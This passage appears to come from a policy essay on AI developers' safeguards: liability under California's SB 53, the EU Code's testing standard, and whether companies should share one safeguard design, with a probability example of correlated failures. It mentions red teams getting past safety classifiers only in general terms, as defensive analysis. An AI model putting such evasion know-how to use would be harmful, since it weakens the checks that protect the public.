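SB 53 doesn't give victims a new right to sue over a weak safeguard, because only the state's attorney general can seek its penalties. But the law leaves a developer's other legal duties in place, so complying with it isn't a complete defence to a negligence claim. A published framework could also help a victim's lawyers if it showed that the company thought a precaution was necessary but left it out.

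Official guidance can influence what courts and regulators expect. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. The Code also comes close to Hand's view of custom. Under the Code, companies should test their safeguards with techniques that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a company that tested only as well as its competitors might fall short.

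### The case for one shared design

Developers who use similar safeguards can learn from each other's failures. If a red team finds a way past one company's classifier, a warning is more useful to other companies that have a similar classifier to test and retrain. The companies that did badly in FAR.AI's test could probably improve quickly by copying those that did better. Imitation is a good way to spread a safeguard that works, and it is much faster than waiting for each company to adopt it after a disaster of its own.

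A common design also makes comparison easier. Testers can run the same attacks on several companies' models, and customers can ask each supplier the same questions. A small developer could adopt a tested design instead of inventing one, although it might not be able to afford the staff for monitoring and vetting.

The main objection is that developers who use the same design can share the same weaknesses. They may train classifiers on similar synthetic examples, hire the same red teams and overlook the same kinds of attack. They may also stop looking for a better design once everyone has accepted the four layers. And a company can adopt the parts that customers and officials expect without making them work well. DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts this when an organisation gains more from looking respectable than from improving its results.

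A simple calculation shows when a shared weakness matters. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of a serious safeguard failure in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is about 27%:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

If all three have exactly the same weaknesses, they fail together, and both chances are 10%. An attacker who needs only one unguarded model is therefore more likely to find one when the designs differ. This makes a shared design less dangerous than it first seems, at least for attackers who can easily switch between companies.

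A shared failure would be much worse, however. Every company would have to repair its safeguards at the same time, and if a government withdrew the affected models, defenders might lose all of their best tools. A method that worked on every major model would also be more useful to criminals. More of them would look for one, and the chance of failure might rise above 10%. Companies could lower that chance again by sharing what they learn and acting quickly enough on each other's warnings.

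A standard could set the results that safeguards must achieve, such as how much expert effort they must withstand and how many harmless requests they may block, and let each company choose its own design. The EU Code already leaves the choice of method open, but it sets no common thresholds. With them, companies could still share attacks and test results without all depending on the same classifier.
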